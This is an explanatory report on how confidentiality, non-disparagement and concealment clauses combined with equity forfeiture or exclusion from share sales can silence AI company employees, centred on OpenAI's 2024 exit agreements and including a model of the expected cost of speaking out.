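# Non-disclosure agreements, equity and what AI employees can say

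## What do AI employees sign, and how are they paid?

Researchers at companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) promise to keep their employer's secrets and sometimes promise not to criticise it. Much of their pay comes as equity, meaning a stake in the company's ownership or profits. Both arrangements are ordinary in the technology industry. They matter for AI safety because a company's own staff are often the first to know that a model behaves dangerously or that managers cut a test short, and the company can make their equity depend on their silence. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had terms linking the two in its exit papers until journalists published them in May 2024.

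The example below shows how the documents fit together for a hypothetical researcher who joins an AI company in California, stays for three years and resigns. It reflects typical American practice, but the details vary from firm to firm.

### Joining

Along with her offer letter, a new employee signs a confidentiality agreement, which usually also gives the company ownership of whatever she invents at work. The agreement is a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a promise not to reveal specified information, whether or not it is critical of the company. It tends to cover a broad range of information (model designs, training data, source code, unreleased products) and normally outlasts the job. If she tells a friend at a rival laboratory how her employer trains its models, she breaks the NDA, even if she meant it as praise.

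A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company, even with true or public information. Suppose an employee says in an interview that the company rushed the safety tests on its latest model, and her only evidence is two dates on the company's own blog. She has revealed no secret, so she has kept to her NDA, but she has broken a non-disparagement clause if she signed one. If she supports the remark with the internal test schedule, she has broken both. This difference matters a lot to someone who wants to warn the public, because a person under an NDA alone can still give opinions and argue from published facts. Companies ask for non-disparagement more often when employees leave than when they join, though some include it in the first-day papers.

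Most agreements of either kind contain carve-outs, which are exceptions to the restriction. A common one lets the employee report suspected lawbreaking to a regulator, and another lets her testify when a court orders it. The wording matters because a carve-out for reports to government agencies doesn't permit her to speak to a journalist, an outside researcher or a member of the public.

She may also sign an arbitration clause, which requires her and the company to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Arbitrators normally hold hearings in private, so a dispute over something she said may leave no public record.

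### The equity grant

Her offer letter also promises equity, which comes in several forms.

An option is the right to buy a share later at a price the company fixes when it grants the option. If the company grows and its shares become worth more than that price, the employee gains the difference. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is an extreme case. It sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, while its outstanding options had an average purchase price of $2.91, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). Someone with 10,000 options at that average would pay $29,100 for shares worth $830,000 at the offer price, before tax.

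Restricted stock is shares that an employee holds from the start but has to give back if she leaves too early. Large companies more commonly use restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares once she has met certain conditions, usually a period of service. Before its 2025 restructuring, OpenAI instead used profit participation units (PPUs), which were claims on the company's future profits.

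Whatever form the equity takes, employees earn it in instalments, or "vest", over time. Typically, a quarter of the grant vests after one year, with nothing before then, and the rest vests monthly or quarterly over the next three years. Competition for staff has loosened these schedules at leading AI companies. OpenAI dropped a six-month wait before equity starts to vest, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Sets Record With $1.5 Million Average Stock Grants Per Employee*.

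On the four-year schedule, a researcher who resigns after three years has vested three quarters of her grant. She loses the last quarter, which people in the industry consider normal. Employees tend to think of vested equity in the same way as salary already in the bank.

Whether that belief is correct depends on the documents behind the grant. Forfeiture is the loss of equity that the company has already granted. Clawback is the company's recovery of that equity, which can extend to the proceeds of shares she has sold. Employees routinely forfeit unvested equity when they leave, but companies that reserve a power over vested equity usually limit it to fraud or other serious misconduct. The grant letter may run to a page or two and give little beyond the number of units and the vesting dates. By accepting it, she also accepts the equity plan and, at some companies, the founding agreement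 of the legal entity that issues the units. These long documents set out what happens when she leaves, whether the company may buy back her equity, and whether she must sign anything further to keep it. They commonly give the board, or one of its committees, the final say on how to interpret the rules. OpenAI's condition about exit papers was in documents of this kind, where a new employee was unlikely to notice it.

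### Selling private shares

Vested equity in a private company is hard to turn into money. No exchange quotes a price for it. The plan rules usually forbid an employee to sell without the company's consent, and they often give the company the first right to buy if the employee finds a buyer.

In practice, staff wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which holders of a private company's equity may sell it to chosen buyers. The company typically negotiates the price with a group of investors, sets the dates, caps the amount each person may sell, and decides who may take part, including whether former employees can. Years can pass between offers.

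A private employer may have two kinds of control over an employee's equity. It may have the power to cancel her units, and it may also be able to let her keep them but exclude her from tender offers. If tender offers are the only way to sell, units she can never bring to one are worth very little to her. A company's assurance that it "never takes back vested equity" addresses cancellation but not exclusion from tender offers.

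### How much of the pay is equity?

The leading AI companies pay employees far more than earlier technology firms did. Fortune (2026), citing figures in the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's stock-based compensation averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across a staff of roughly 4,000. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* put that at about 34 times what major technology companies typically paid before they went public. OpenAI's total stock-based compensation was 46.2% of its revenue, compared with an average of about 6% at 18 technology companies and 14.6% at Google.

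Those percentages compare stock with revenue, but comparing stock with total pay is more useful to an employee. Equity made up more than half of the average package at OpenAI unless cash pay also averaged more than $1.5 million, which seems very unlikely for a staff of 4,000. A few researchers with very large grants can raise the average well above what a typical engineer receives. Stock-based compensation is also an accounting expense based on the grants' estimated value, and employees may end up with much more or much less.

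Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on employee compensation in the third quarter of 2026, or $106,920 per worker per month, according to *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026), which drew on the company's prospectus. That is close to $1.3 million a year each. At the $83 offer price, the shares behind all outstanding options and restricted stock units were worth $232.5 billion. EconoTimes divided that by about 5,300 employees to get $43.9 million each, some 34 years of pay at the third-quarter rate.

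*Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) overstates what employees had in hand when it describes the total as a windfall they were "sitting on". About $85 billion of it was in stock units that had not vested on the day trading began, so their holders still had to stay in the job to receive them. The options would cost about $5.2 billion to exercise, and employees would also owe tax. The prospectus gives no breakdown by person, but even after these deductions, an ordinary employee could easily have most of her wealth in one company's stock.

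### Which companies are on the stock market?

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the general public. The shares then trade on an exchange, so an employee with vested shares can in principle sell them through a broker on any trading day, without needing a place in a tender offer.

Several of the main AI developers have now reached that point, two of them within the past six months. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose shares have traded since 2004, and Meta has been public since 2012. SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June 2026 and raised $75 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Anthropic followed on 19 November and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

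OpenAI took the first formal step towards going public in June 2026, when it filed confidential IPO paperwork with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator. "We have not decided on timing yet," the company said in a statement, adding that some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). While it stays private, staff who want to sell their shares depend on the sales it chooses to organise.

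Anthropic's staff were in a similar position until very recently. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before an IPO, Anthropic told investors that its main class of stock had never traded on a public market. The filing also describes a class of shares for employees. These shares carry votes on a few matters but no economic rights, so they are not part of employees' pay.

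Control over sales also passes to employees in stages. Shareholders usually promise the banks running an IPO that they will hold their shares for a set period, in an agreement called a lock-up. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) puts the total available for sale that day at up to 315 million shares, whose holders included former employees and consultants as well as current staff and officers. More shares become available for sale on 15 December and on three dates in January and February 2027, and the rest follow in stages after each set of financial results. The share price can fall while employees wait to sell. The shares opened at $111.50 on the first day and closed at $88.30 on the second.

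Once the lock-up after a listing expires, the company has only modest control over when employees sell. It can forbid them to trade in the weeks before it publishes results, and the law forbids them to trade on important information that isn't public. The company can no longer control sales through tender offers, but its plan rules still apply. If those rules let it cancel awards, it can still do so, although shares already in an employee's own brokerage account are much harder to take back. Listing therefore helps most with vested equity that employees have moved to their own accounts, and does nothing for equity they have yet to earn.

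### Leaving

When the researcher resigns, the company sends her an exit agreement. The main part is usually a general release, in which she waives her legal claims against the company, such as claims over unpaid bonuses or discrimination. A general release does not by itself limit what she can say. But companies often add other promises to the same document, so a person who agreed years earlier to sign "a general release" on departure may be asked to agree to much more than a waiver of claims.

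The agreement is also likely to include a non-disparagement clause. In a one-sided clause, only the employee promises not to criticize the company. In a mutual clause, the company also promises not to criticize her, though its promise often covers only official statements and a few named executives, since no employer can take responsibility for what thousands of staff say about a former colleague. A mutual clause gives her reputation some protection, but it restricts what she can tell the public just as much as a one-sided clause does.

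Another is a concealment clause, which forbids her to reveal that the agreement exists or what is in it. If a former safety researcher says nothing about her old employer, outsiders cannot tell whether she has no complaints or is bound by a contract, and she is not allowed to explain. Colleagues who are thinking of leaving cannot learn from her what they will have to sign.

Consideration is what each side gives in return for the other's promise, and without it a contract generally does not bind. A departing employee usually receives severance pay as consideration, which is money the company did not already owe her.

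An employee who dislikes the terms of an ordinary exit agreement can turn down the severance and keep her vested equity and her freedom to speak, subject to the NDA she signed on joining. But if the company offers no new money and instead makes her signature a condition of keeping or selling her vested equity, refusing puts at risk what may be most of her past pay. Whether a court would treat that as valid consideration is debatable, and she has to decide before a court has ruled, often within days or weeks.

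## What did OpenAI's exit papers demand?

For about five years, employees who left OpenAI without signing its exit agreement stood to lose all their vested equity. Signing it meant promising never to criticise the company or reveal the agreement's terms. Most people signed, according to Vox, which published a set of the papers in May 2024. The wording of the contracts differs in a couple of places from journalists' descriptions of it.

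### The condition in the grant papers

Before the 2025 restructuring, employees held their PPUs through two holding companies, Aestas, LLC and Aestas Management Company, LLC. Each employee accepted a unit grant agreement, and section 4 required her to sign a release of claims when she left. The governing contract of one holding company, OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (10 April 2023), contained the fuller rule.

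Under that contract, a person who left had 60 days to deliver a general release. If she missed the deadline, the company would treat her units as "cancelled and reduced to zero" from the day she left, and she had to return any payments she had received on them since then. The rule affected only her vested units, because the unvested ones had already lapsed.

A new employee who did read this condition had little reason to worry if she had no plans to sue, since she would give up little by waiving her legal claims. But the contract also required the release to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", so OpenAI could write the text. The contract protected a few of her rights, such as her claims over anything that happened after she left, but none concerned speech. It is debatable whether a duty to sign a release can include a duty not to criticise, since the contract describes only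 a waiver of claims.

When an employee resigned, OpenAI sent a letter reminding them of the condition. The letter (OpenAI, 2024) covered final pay, health insurance and the return of the employee's laptop. It also told the employee that they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep their vested units. The letter declared the employee a "Withdrawn Member" of the holding company, and this change of status started the 60-day period.

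### What the release contained

The release was a separate document of 25 numbered paragraphs. In return for a signature, OpenAI offered only to let the employee "retain all equity Units, if any, vested" on the day she left. It offered no severance pay.

She waived the usual claims, including those for discrimination, unpaid bonuses and retaliation for whistleblowing, as far as the law allows. That waiver alone would have matched the "general release" in her grant papers, but the document also restricted her speech in three ways.

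The non-disparagement clause barred a departing employee from making "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". It had no end date and no exception for true statements. It protected OpenAI and its officers, employees, affiliates and equity holders, but OpenAI made no matching promise about the departing employee. A former researcher who published an accurate article about weak safety testing, or who criticised an OpenAI investor, would have had good reason to fear that she was in breach.

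The confidentiality clause repeated and widened the NDA she had signed on joining. Its examples of secret information included not only trade secrets and computer programs but also "policies", "staffing", "practices" and "philosophies". She needed written consent from the chief operating officer to disclose any of it.

The concealment clause required the departing employee to keep the terms of the release confidential "now and forever". She could show them to her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family (spouse or partner, parents and children). If her father then told a friend about them, she was liable for the breach.

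Kelsey Piper (2024) first revealed the agreement in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, and reported that signatories violated it even by acknowledging that it existed. The 2024 release forbids disclosing the terms and the settlement amount but doesn't mention the agreement's existence, though OpenAI used more than one version. The difference is small in practice, because a person who says "I signed something, so I can't comment" has more or less disclosed a term.

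The papers made some exceptions. An employee could file charges with a government agency, give it information and take part in its investigations. She could obey a court order, but had to notify OpenAI's human resources department promptly. She could speak about sexual harassment, unless she was the accused, and she kept her rights under the National Labor Relations Act, which protects workers who act together over working conditions. No exception let her warn a journalist, an outside scientist or the public about a dangerous model. She also gave up any money she might receive from an agency's case. Whistleblowers objected to this kind of waiver in a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission in July 2024.

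A departing employee could still lose her equity after signing. If OpenAI established a breach, it could recover what it had given her under the agreement, "including without limitation any equity interests", along with damages and legal costs. Disputes went to private arbitration in San Francisco, where the loser paid the winner's lawyers. So a person who signed in 2024 and gave a critical interview in 2030 could in principle lose units she had fully earned years earlier.

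### Seven days to decide

The grant papers gave a departing employee 60 days to sign a release, but the release became void if she did not sign it within seven. Suppose she resigned on 1 March with $2 million of vested units and received the release that day. The offer would lapse on 8 March, and she would need OpenAI to send another release, because the text had to be acceptable to the company. If she had not signed one by 30 April, she would lose all her units, backdated to 1 March.

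OpenAI gave some departing employees a week to sign a 25-paragraph contract, which is a short time to find an employment lawyer and get advice. When one employee asked for another week in the spring of 2024, a company representative replied by email that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". The representative warned another employee, who wanted two more weeks, that not signing "could impact your equity", and added that "we're just doing things by the book".

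Vox asked four specialists in employment and labour law whether this was normal. One, the California lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual". In the release, the employee also stated that she was signing voluntarily, "without any duress or undue influence", and that she either had a lawyer or had chosen not to have one. Companies include such statements to make their agreements harder to challenge later.

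### Keeping the units but losing the right to sell

One departing employee refused the first agreement OpenAI sent him and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then changed its threat, telling him in the next set of papers that if he didn't sign, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or in any other sale it organised. He could not sell to anyone else without OpenAI's consent, so being excluded would have made his units close to worthless.

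The papers also allowed OpenAI to exclude people who signed them. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024) reported that a former employee who wanted to sell had to be in compliance with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI". People who signed could not know in advance which policies the company would apply, or how.

Former staff already sold their equity on worse terms than current staff. By June 2024, OpenAI had held three rounds of sales, in mid-2021, between April and June 2023, and between November 2023 and March 2024. Former employees typically sold months after current ones. In at least two of the rounds, they could sell up to $2 million each, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. Former employees who had joined competitors could not sell in the official tender and had to sell directly to OpenAI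 or to buyers it had approved.

OpenAI gave reasons for these distinctions in an internal document that CNBC obtained. The company wrote that handling former staff separately avoided delays for current staff. Every participant in a tender also has a legal right to certain information. That had included unannounced details of OpenAI's deals with Microsoft, which OpenAI did not want to give to a competitor's employees. This is a reasonable explanation for a separate process, but it doesn't explain why a former employee who had joined no competitor could sell only a fifth as much as a current employee.

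### The company's wider powers

The employee who hired a lawyer asked what gave OpenAI the right to do this, and the company cited the April 2023 contract. The contract does support its claim to control sales. It let OpenAI's managing entity decide the timing and price of a tender, how many units people could sell and "the unitholders and purchasers who may participate". It set no standard for choosing participants.

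It also let the company buy out a former employee against her will. OpenAI could redeem her units "at any time and in its sole and absolute discretion" for cash equal to their fair market value. Some staff feared that this value might be $0, because that was the fair market value they had reported to the American tax authority for each new grant. That fear was probably overdone. Claims on future profits commonly have a tax value of zero on the day a company grants them, and a redemption years later would require a new valuation. OpenAI told CNBC that it had never required a repurchase at $0. Even at a fair price, a former employee forced to sell would have missed all the later growth in the company's value, which was rising very fast.

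Vox described another clause as allowing OpenAI to reduce the vested equity of "any employee who is terminated by the company" to zero. The clause was narrower than that and applied only when the company removed someone from the holding company on certain grounds. Two of these were technical breaches of the ownership rules. The important one was a good-faith finding that the person's continued membership would be "materially adverse to the interests of the Company", or that there was "Cause" to remove them. OpenAI could have tried to use this ground against a prominent critic, but it would have needed to defend the finding as honest, a stricter requirement than Vox's wording implies.

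### How the terms became public

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI forecasting and governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit papers. His vested equity was worth nearly $2 million at the time, and he expected to lose it. He wrote that he left because he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership". Because he hadn't signed, he could also say publicly that he had refused, which let outsiders know that the papers existed.

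Two more senior people resigned in mid-May, co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led the team working on the control of future AI systems. Outsiders speculated about the reasons, but few former employees helped them. Piper suggested why on 17 May, when she reported that the exit agreement barred leavers for life from criticising OpenAI, and that anyone who refused to sign it or broke it could lose all their vested equity. OpenAI did not respond to her request for comment.

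Sam Altman, the chief executive, answered on X the next day. "Vested equity is vested equity, full stop," he wrote, adding that OpenAI had never clawed any back and would not do so from people who declined to sign. He conceded that the exit papers had contained "a provision about potential equity cancellation" and said this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company. He wrote of the provision, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He said the team had been fixing the paperwork for about a month, and invited worried former employees to contact him.

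Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave staff a similar account. He acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019, said the team had noticed it about a month earlier, and took the blame for the delay.

Piper published her second article on 22 May, this time with documents. Kwon and Diane Yoon, the vice president in charge of personnel, had signed the exit letter, which tied the units to the release in one plain sentence. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release. All three signatures on the April 2023 contract, which made vested equity conditional on a release, were Altman's. He signed once for the managing entity and twice under a power of attorney for the members of the holding company, so he had signed for both sides. OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked whether this contradicted his apology.

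OpenAI said it never took away vested equity, and no former employee in Vox's or CNBC's reporting described a cancellation. But a departing employee with a week to decide could not have known whether the company would carry out the cancellation described in its letter.

### The memo of 23 May 2024

The day after the documents appeared, OpenAI wrote to its former employees that, whether or not they had signed, the company "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units". CNBC (2024) reported that OpenAI also promised not to enforce the non-disparagement terms they had agreed to, or the non-solicitation terms, which barred them from recruiting former colleagues. The company would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. "We're incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now," a spokesperson said.

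The memo did much more for former staff than Altman's post had. The post required each of them to approach Altman about a contract whose terms they had promised to keep secret. The memo went to people who had never complained, and it covered those who had refused to sign, including Kokotajlo. Ars Technica's *OpenAI backpedals on scandalous tactic to silence former employees* (2024) noted that one recipient, Andrew Carr, posted the full text on X, so other former staff could compare it with what they had received.

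OpenAI released former employees from non-disparagement "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". The amnesty therefore covered the standard 2024 exit agreement, which was one-sided. Mutual clauses probably belonged to people who had negotiated their own exits, who tend to be senior. If so, the exception left the restriction in place for some of the people best placed to describe how OpenAI's leaders made decisions. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company confirmed that it was releasing "a majority" of past employees, which is too vague to show how many remained bound.

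Former employees also remained under their NDAs, so they could now criticise the company but not disclose its internal test results as evidence.

The memo dealt with cancellation, but Piper pointed out that OpenAI had not yet promised to stop excluding people from sales. In late May a former employee wrote to ask whether OpenAI would bar anyone from tender offers or force anyone to sell, and under what circumstances. He told CNBC he had received no answer. Another, who had just resigned, wrote on the company's internal Slack that leadership's responses had "completely broken" his trust. He asked how Altman expected people to trust him with advanced AI after OpenAI had failed at "the much more basic task" of not threatening departing employees.

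OpenAI told CNBC on 10 June that all "eligible" current and former employees had been able to sell at the same price, "regardless of where they work or what they signed at departure". If that is right, the company never carried out its threat to exclude people who refused to sign. But OpenAI did not specify in its reply who counted as eligible, and an equal price did little to help anyone with a much lower cap on how much they could sell.

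### New rules for selling

OpenAI changed the rules later that month, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). In a document shared through its equity software, the company gave current and former staff the same sales limit. Former employees working for competitors would join tenders on the same terms as other former employees. OpenAI also promised not to enforce any provision that forced people to sell at fair market value, and to rewrite the contracts accordingly.

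Current employees kept one advantage. If holders wanted to sell more equity than investors had agreed to buy, OpenAI would fill current employees' sell orders first and reduce everyone else's. This could matter a good deal in a popular sale, but the priority depends on whether someone still works at OpenAI, not on what they have said about the company.

Later sales suggest that the company kept its word. Fortune (2024) reported that the looser rules for the December 2024 tender might even let Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark sell any OpenAI shares they still held. All three had left OpenAI to found Anthropic, its closest competitor. In August 2025, current and former employees were planning to sell about $6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation, according to Fortune (2025).

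A smaller complaint, about donating equity to charity, took longer to settle. OpenAI had occasionally let current employees donate vested equity, which brings tax benefits, but had told staff that former employees might not be included. The June 2024 document did not address this. Field (2025), in *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity*, reported that the company let former staff donate in November 2025, after years in which neither current nor former employees could.

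### Who knew about the terms?

In his apology for the equity cancellation provision, Altman said he had not known about it, but the contract he signed in April 2023 contains it. That casts doubt on his statement but doesn't prove he had read the provision. The 60-day rule is on page 51 of a dense legal agreement, and chief executives regularly sign long documents on their lawyers' advice. His signature is weaker evidence that he knew about the non-disparagement clause, which was in the release that Lightcap signed. Altman could have known that leavers had to sign a release without knowing what his staff had put in it.

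Kwon's position is harder to defend. He signed the two-page letter as general counsel, the company's chief lawyer. He didn't deny that the provision had existed since 2019, but said nobody had caught it. That spring, however, representatives had told departing staff that their equity depended on signing, which is hard to reconcile with his explanation.

Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, raised the exit agreements in court in April 2025. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, was suing to stop it from becoming an ordinary for-profit business, and twelve former employees asked to file a brief written by Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig. Kokotajlo was among the twelve, NBC San Diego reported. They mainly argued that the conversion would betray people who had joined or funded OpenAI because of its mission. Markov attached a sworn declaration in which he called Altman "a person of low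 integrity who had directly lied to employees", according to Fortune (2025). He alleged that Altman had lied about how much he knew about the exit agreements and how far he was involved in them.

According to Futurism's summary, Markov said that Altman denied at a company-wide meeting that he knew about the terms, and that Vox then published the papers with Altman's signature. Markov can speak first-hand about what Altman told staff, but he inferred what Altman knew from documents that anyone can read. His declaration therefore adds little new evidence that the denial was false. Markov had moved to Anthropic by then, which gives OpenAI a reason to question his motives, though he was making a serious accusation under oath.

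The court never tested whether Markov was right. When the judge ruled on OpenAI's motions to dismiss Musk's claims, she refused to accept the brief because it contained factual assertions and "does not assist the Court's understanding of the legal issues" before her. Her refusal concerned only the brief's usefulness at an early stage of the lawsuit.

Altman's honesty came up again when Musk's case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) covered his testimony of 12 May, and Ars Technica's *Altman forced to confront claims at OpenAI trial* (2026) reported that he had to answer claims that he was a habitual liar. Musk argued that OpenAI's leaders had misused a charity to which he had donated $38 million. His argument did not depend on the exit papers, and the trial added nothing to what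 the documents show about who knew of those papers in 2023.

### The terms today

Based on OpenAI's public commitments, someone who leaves now should find no non-disparagement clause in the standard exit papers. She keeps her vested equity whether or not she signs, and she can sell as much of it in a tender as a current employee can, unless the sale is oversubscribed. The NDA from her first day still binds her. OpenAI promised to change only its standard paperwork, so someone who negotiates a special exit can still agree to a mutual non-disparagement clause.

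OpenAI made these commitments in memos and press statements, and they concerned units that it has since replaced. An employee's protection in a dispute depends on the wording of her current grant and the plan behind it. Companies normally attach their equity plans to their public IPO filings. OpenAI's June 2026 filing was confidential, so outsiders cannot yet use it to check whether the new plan leaves out the old powers over vested equity.

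## How does equity make a promise of silence stronger?

If a former employee criticised her old company, most of any good it did would go to other people, while she alone would bear the loss. Even a modest expected loss may therefore keep her quiet. Tying her promise of silence to her equity makes that expected loss much larger, because more money is at stake and the company can take it without going to court.

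### Who has to sue

To enforce an ordinary non-disparagement clause, a company has to bring a claim, prove that the former employee broke the clause and usually prove how much money it lost as a result. It would struggle to show that one interview with a former researcher cost it any particular sum, and a lawsuit would draw more attention to the interview. Some contracts fix the damages in advance, but courts can refuse to enforce a figure that is out of proportion to the likely harm.

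Under a forfeiture clause, the company can cancel an employee's units in its own records. Lawyers call such a clause self-executing because it takes effect without a court order. To challenge the cancellation, she has to find a lawyer, bring a case and do without the money until it ends. The company doesn't have to show that her words harmed it.

The Supreme Court of Delaware, where Anthropic and many other American companies are incorporated, has accepted forfeiture for employees who leave to join a competitor. In *LKQ Corporation v. Robert Rutledge*, Chief Justice Seitz (2024) considered a plant manager at a car-parts company who earned $109,000 a year and left for a competitor in 2021. LKQ sought the proceeds of eight years of his stock awards. Seitz advised that judges should not review such a condition for reasonableness, since employees remain free to compete and the employer "need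 not confer the deferred benefit" on someone who agreed to forfeit it if they competed.

Rutledge had not criticised anyone, and the court left open a possible exception for cases where a clawback is so harsh that an unsophisticated employee has no real choice. LKQ also had to sue, because Rutledge had already sold the shares. A company can enforce forfeiture without suing only while it still controls the equity.

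### The expected cost of speaking

A simple formula shows how much difference this makes:

**expected cost of speaking = q × [(1 − c) × E + L]**

Here q is the chance that the company acts against her, c is the chance that a court reverses that action, E is the value of her equity and L is her legal costs. The figures that follow are illustrative.

Suppose she has $2 million of vested equity and thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the company will cancel it if she speaks (q = 0.2). She gives herself an even chance in court (c = 0.5) and expects to spend $200,000 on lawyers. If the company cancels the equity, her expected loss is half its value, or $1 million, plus the $200,000 in legal costs. Her expected loss from speaking is one fifth of that $1.2 million total, or $240,000.

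Under an ordinary clause, the company is less likely to act, because it has to start the lawsuit itself. Suppose q is 0.05. If the company sues, she has the same legal costs and an even chance of paying $100,000 in damages, for an expected loss of $250,000. The expected cost of speaking is therefore $12,500.

In this example, forfeiture multiplies the expected cost of speaking by about 19, because the company is more likely to act (a factor of 4) and the employee loses more (a factor of 4.8). If a company reassures staff that it has never used the power, q falls, but their equity is still at stake.

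The formula assumes that she would go to court, which makes financial sense only if c × E is greater than L. With $300,000 of equity and an even chance of winning, she would spend $200,000 to gain an expected $150,000, so she would probably give up the units. Forfeiture is therefore close to final for junior staff with small holdings. A rule that the loser pays both sides' lawyers, like the one in OpenAI's 2024 release, makes a doubtful case even riskier to bring. If each side spends $200,000 and she has a one-in-four chance of winning, her expected legal bill rises from $200,000 to $300,000.

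The expected cost of the risk also understates how bad it looks to someone with most of her wealth in one company. Economists often model risk aversion by assuming that losing a given percentage of a person's wealth hurts equally whether they are rich or poor. On that assumption, if the employee has $500,000 besides her $2 million of equity, she would pay about $494,000 to avoid the risk, roughly twice its expected cost.

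The amount at risk can also grow after she signs. If the promise has no end date and her units triple in value, the expected cost of the same remark rises from $240,000 to $640,000.

None of this predicts what a particular person will do. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers even though he expected to lose nearly $2 million. But few people will speak out if they must be willing to give up that much.

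### Blocking sales instead of cancelling units

A private company can put similar pressure on a former employee by keeping her out of tender offers. Her units stay in her name, so the company can truthfully say it took nothing. OpenAI threatened one departing employee with this exclusion after he refused to sign, and SpaceX also controlled its staff's share sales before it went public.

Suppose exclusion from sales halves the value of her $2 million of units. With q at 0.2, the expected cost of speaking is $200,000 before legal costs, if no court reverses the decision. That is not far below the figure for cancellation. She may also have a weaker case, because a contract that lets the company choose who takes part in a sale gives a judge few standards for reviewing that choice.

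How much she loses by being excluded from a tender depends on when she could otherwise sell. If the company is about to go public, she loses perhaps a year of access to her money. If it plans to stay private indefinitely, she may never be able to sell. A company that lets her into one tender can still exclude her from the next, so she has a reason to stay quiet between them.

An employee also can't pay for a lawsuit with equity she can't sell. If she has $2 million in units and $50,000 in the bank, she cannot pay a lawyer $200,000. She might find one who will work for a share of the winnings, but only if the case looks strong.

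### Why an unused threat can work

Her decision depends on her own estimate of q. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, so the true rate of cancellation may have been zero, but departing staff had no good way to find that out.

Secrecy is the main reason. To estimate q, she would want to know what happened to earlier critics. A concealment clause stops former colleagues from telling her what they signed, and if most of them also keep quiet about the company, she has few critics to learn from.

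Laplace's rule of succession, a standard statistical rule of thumb, gives a sense of the effect. It estimates the chance of an event as the number of times it has happened plus one, divided by the number of cases observed plus two. If she knew of 20 people who had criticised the company and kept their units, q would be 1 in 22, or about 5%. If she knew of no cases at all, q would be one half. With the other figures unchanged, the expected cost of speaking is about $55,000 in the first case and $600,000 in the second. Few people would do this calculation, but anyone who has only the company's threatening letter to go on is likely to take the threat seriously.

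A short deadline makes it harder for an employee to judge a threat to her equity. An experienced employment lawyer could tell her how often companies carry out such threats and how courts have treated them, but she may not find one within a week. Vague discretion also makes more remarks feel dangerous. If the company may act whenever it judges that someone has harmed its interests, she can't be sure that a mild comment on a podcast is safe.

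Stories about other whistleblowers are unlikely to reassure her. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that 57–67% of the whistleblowers in its sample suffered retaliation, and that fear of it discouraged people in over 40% of cases. Those figures include many forms of retaliation besides lost equity, and the cases documented well enough to study may have been unusually bitter. Still, they suggest that a q of 0.2 isn't unreasonably high.

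A company can make its staff worry less without changing their contracts. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) discusses outside reviewers interviewing employees about whether an AI company is following its own safety rules. It warns that staff may hold back for fear of breaching their confidentiality agreements, and recommends that managers explain exactly what those agreements cover. A written list of things that employees may say to reviewers would lower q.

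### Owning shares in the company you criticise

Equity can discourage criticism even if nobody has signed anything. If a researcher's remarks lower the company's value, they also lower the value of her own shares. A 1% fall would cost our employee $20,000, which is more than the $12,500 expected cost of breaking an ordinary clause.

One person's criticism will rarely have that effect at a very large company. Anthropic has about 13.4 billion shares outstanding, according to MarketWatch, so at the $83 offer price a 1% fall would erase about $11 billion in market value. If she thinks her remarks have a one-in-ten chance of causing such a fall, her expected loss is only $2,000.

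Her colleagues' losses may weigh on her more. The same 1% fall would reduce the value of Anthropic employees' equity by about $2.3 billion, or an average of $440,000 each. Someone who raises an alarm just before a big product launch may be threatening her friends' house purchases as well as her own. *Third-party compliance reviews* similarly warns that self-censorship is a particular concern when a model launch or a rise in the company's market value acts as a collective reward.

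Researchers have tested this idea on accounting fraud, where the link to the share price is much closer. In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (2016), Call, Kedia and Rajgopal studied 784 shareholder actions against 663 companies. While companies were misreporting their finances, they granted ordinary staff options averaging 2.49% of shares outstanding, compared with 1.62% at similar companies that were not misreporting. Among the misreporting companies, the average was 2.44% where no employee blew the whistle and 1.37% where one did. Call and colleagues concluded that options discourage employees from reporting fraud, which gives managers a reason to grant more of them.

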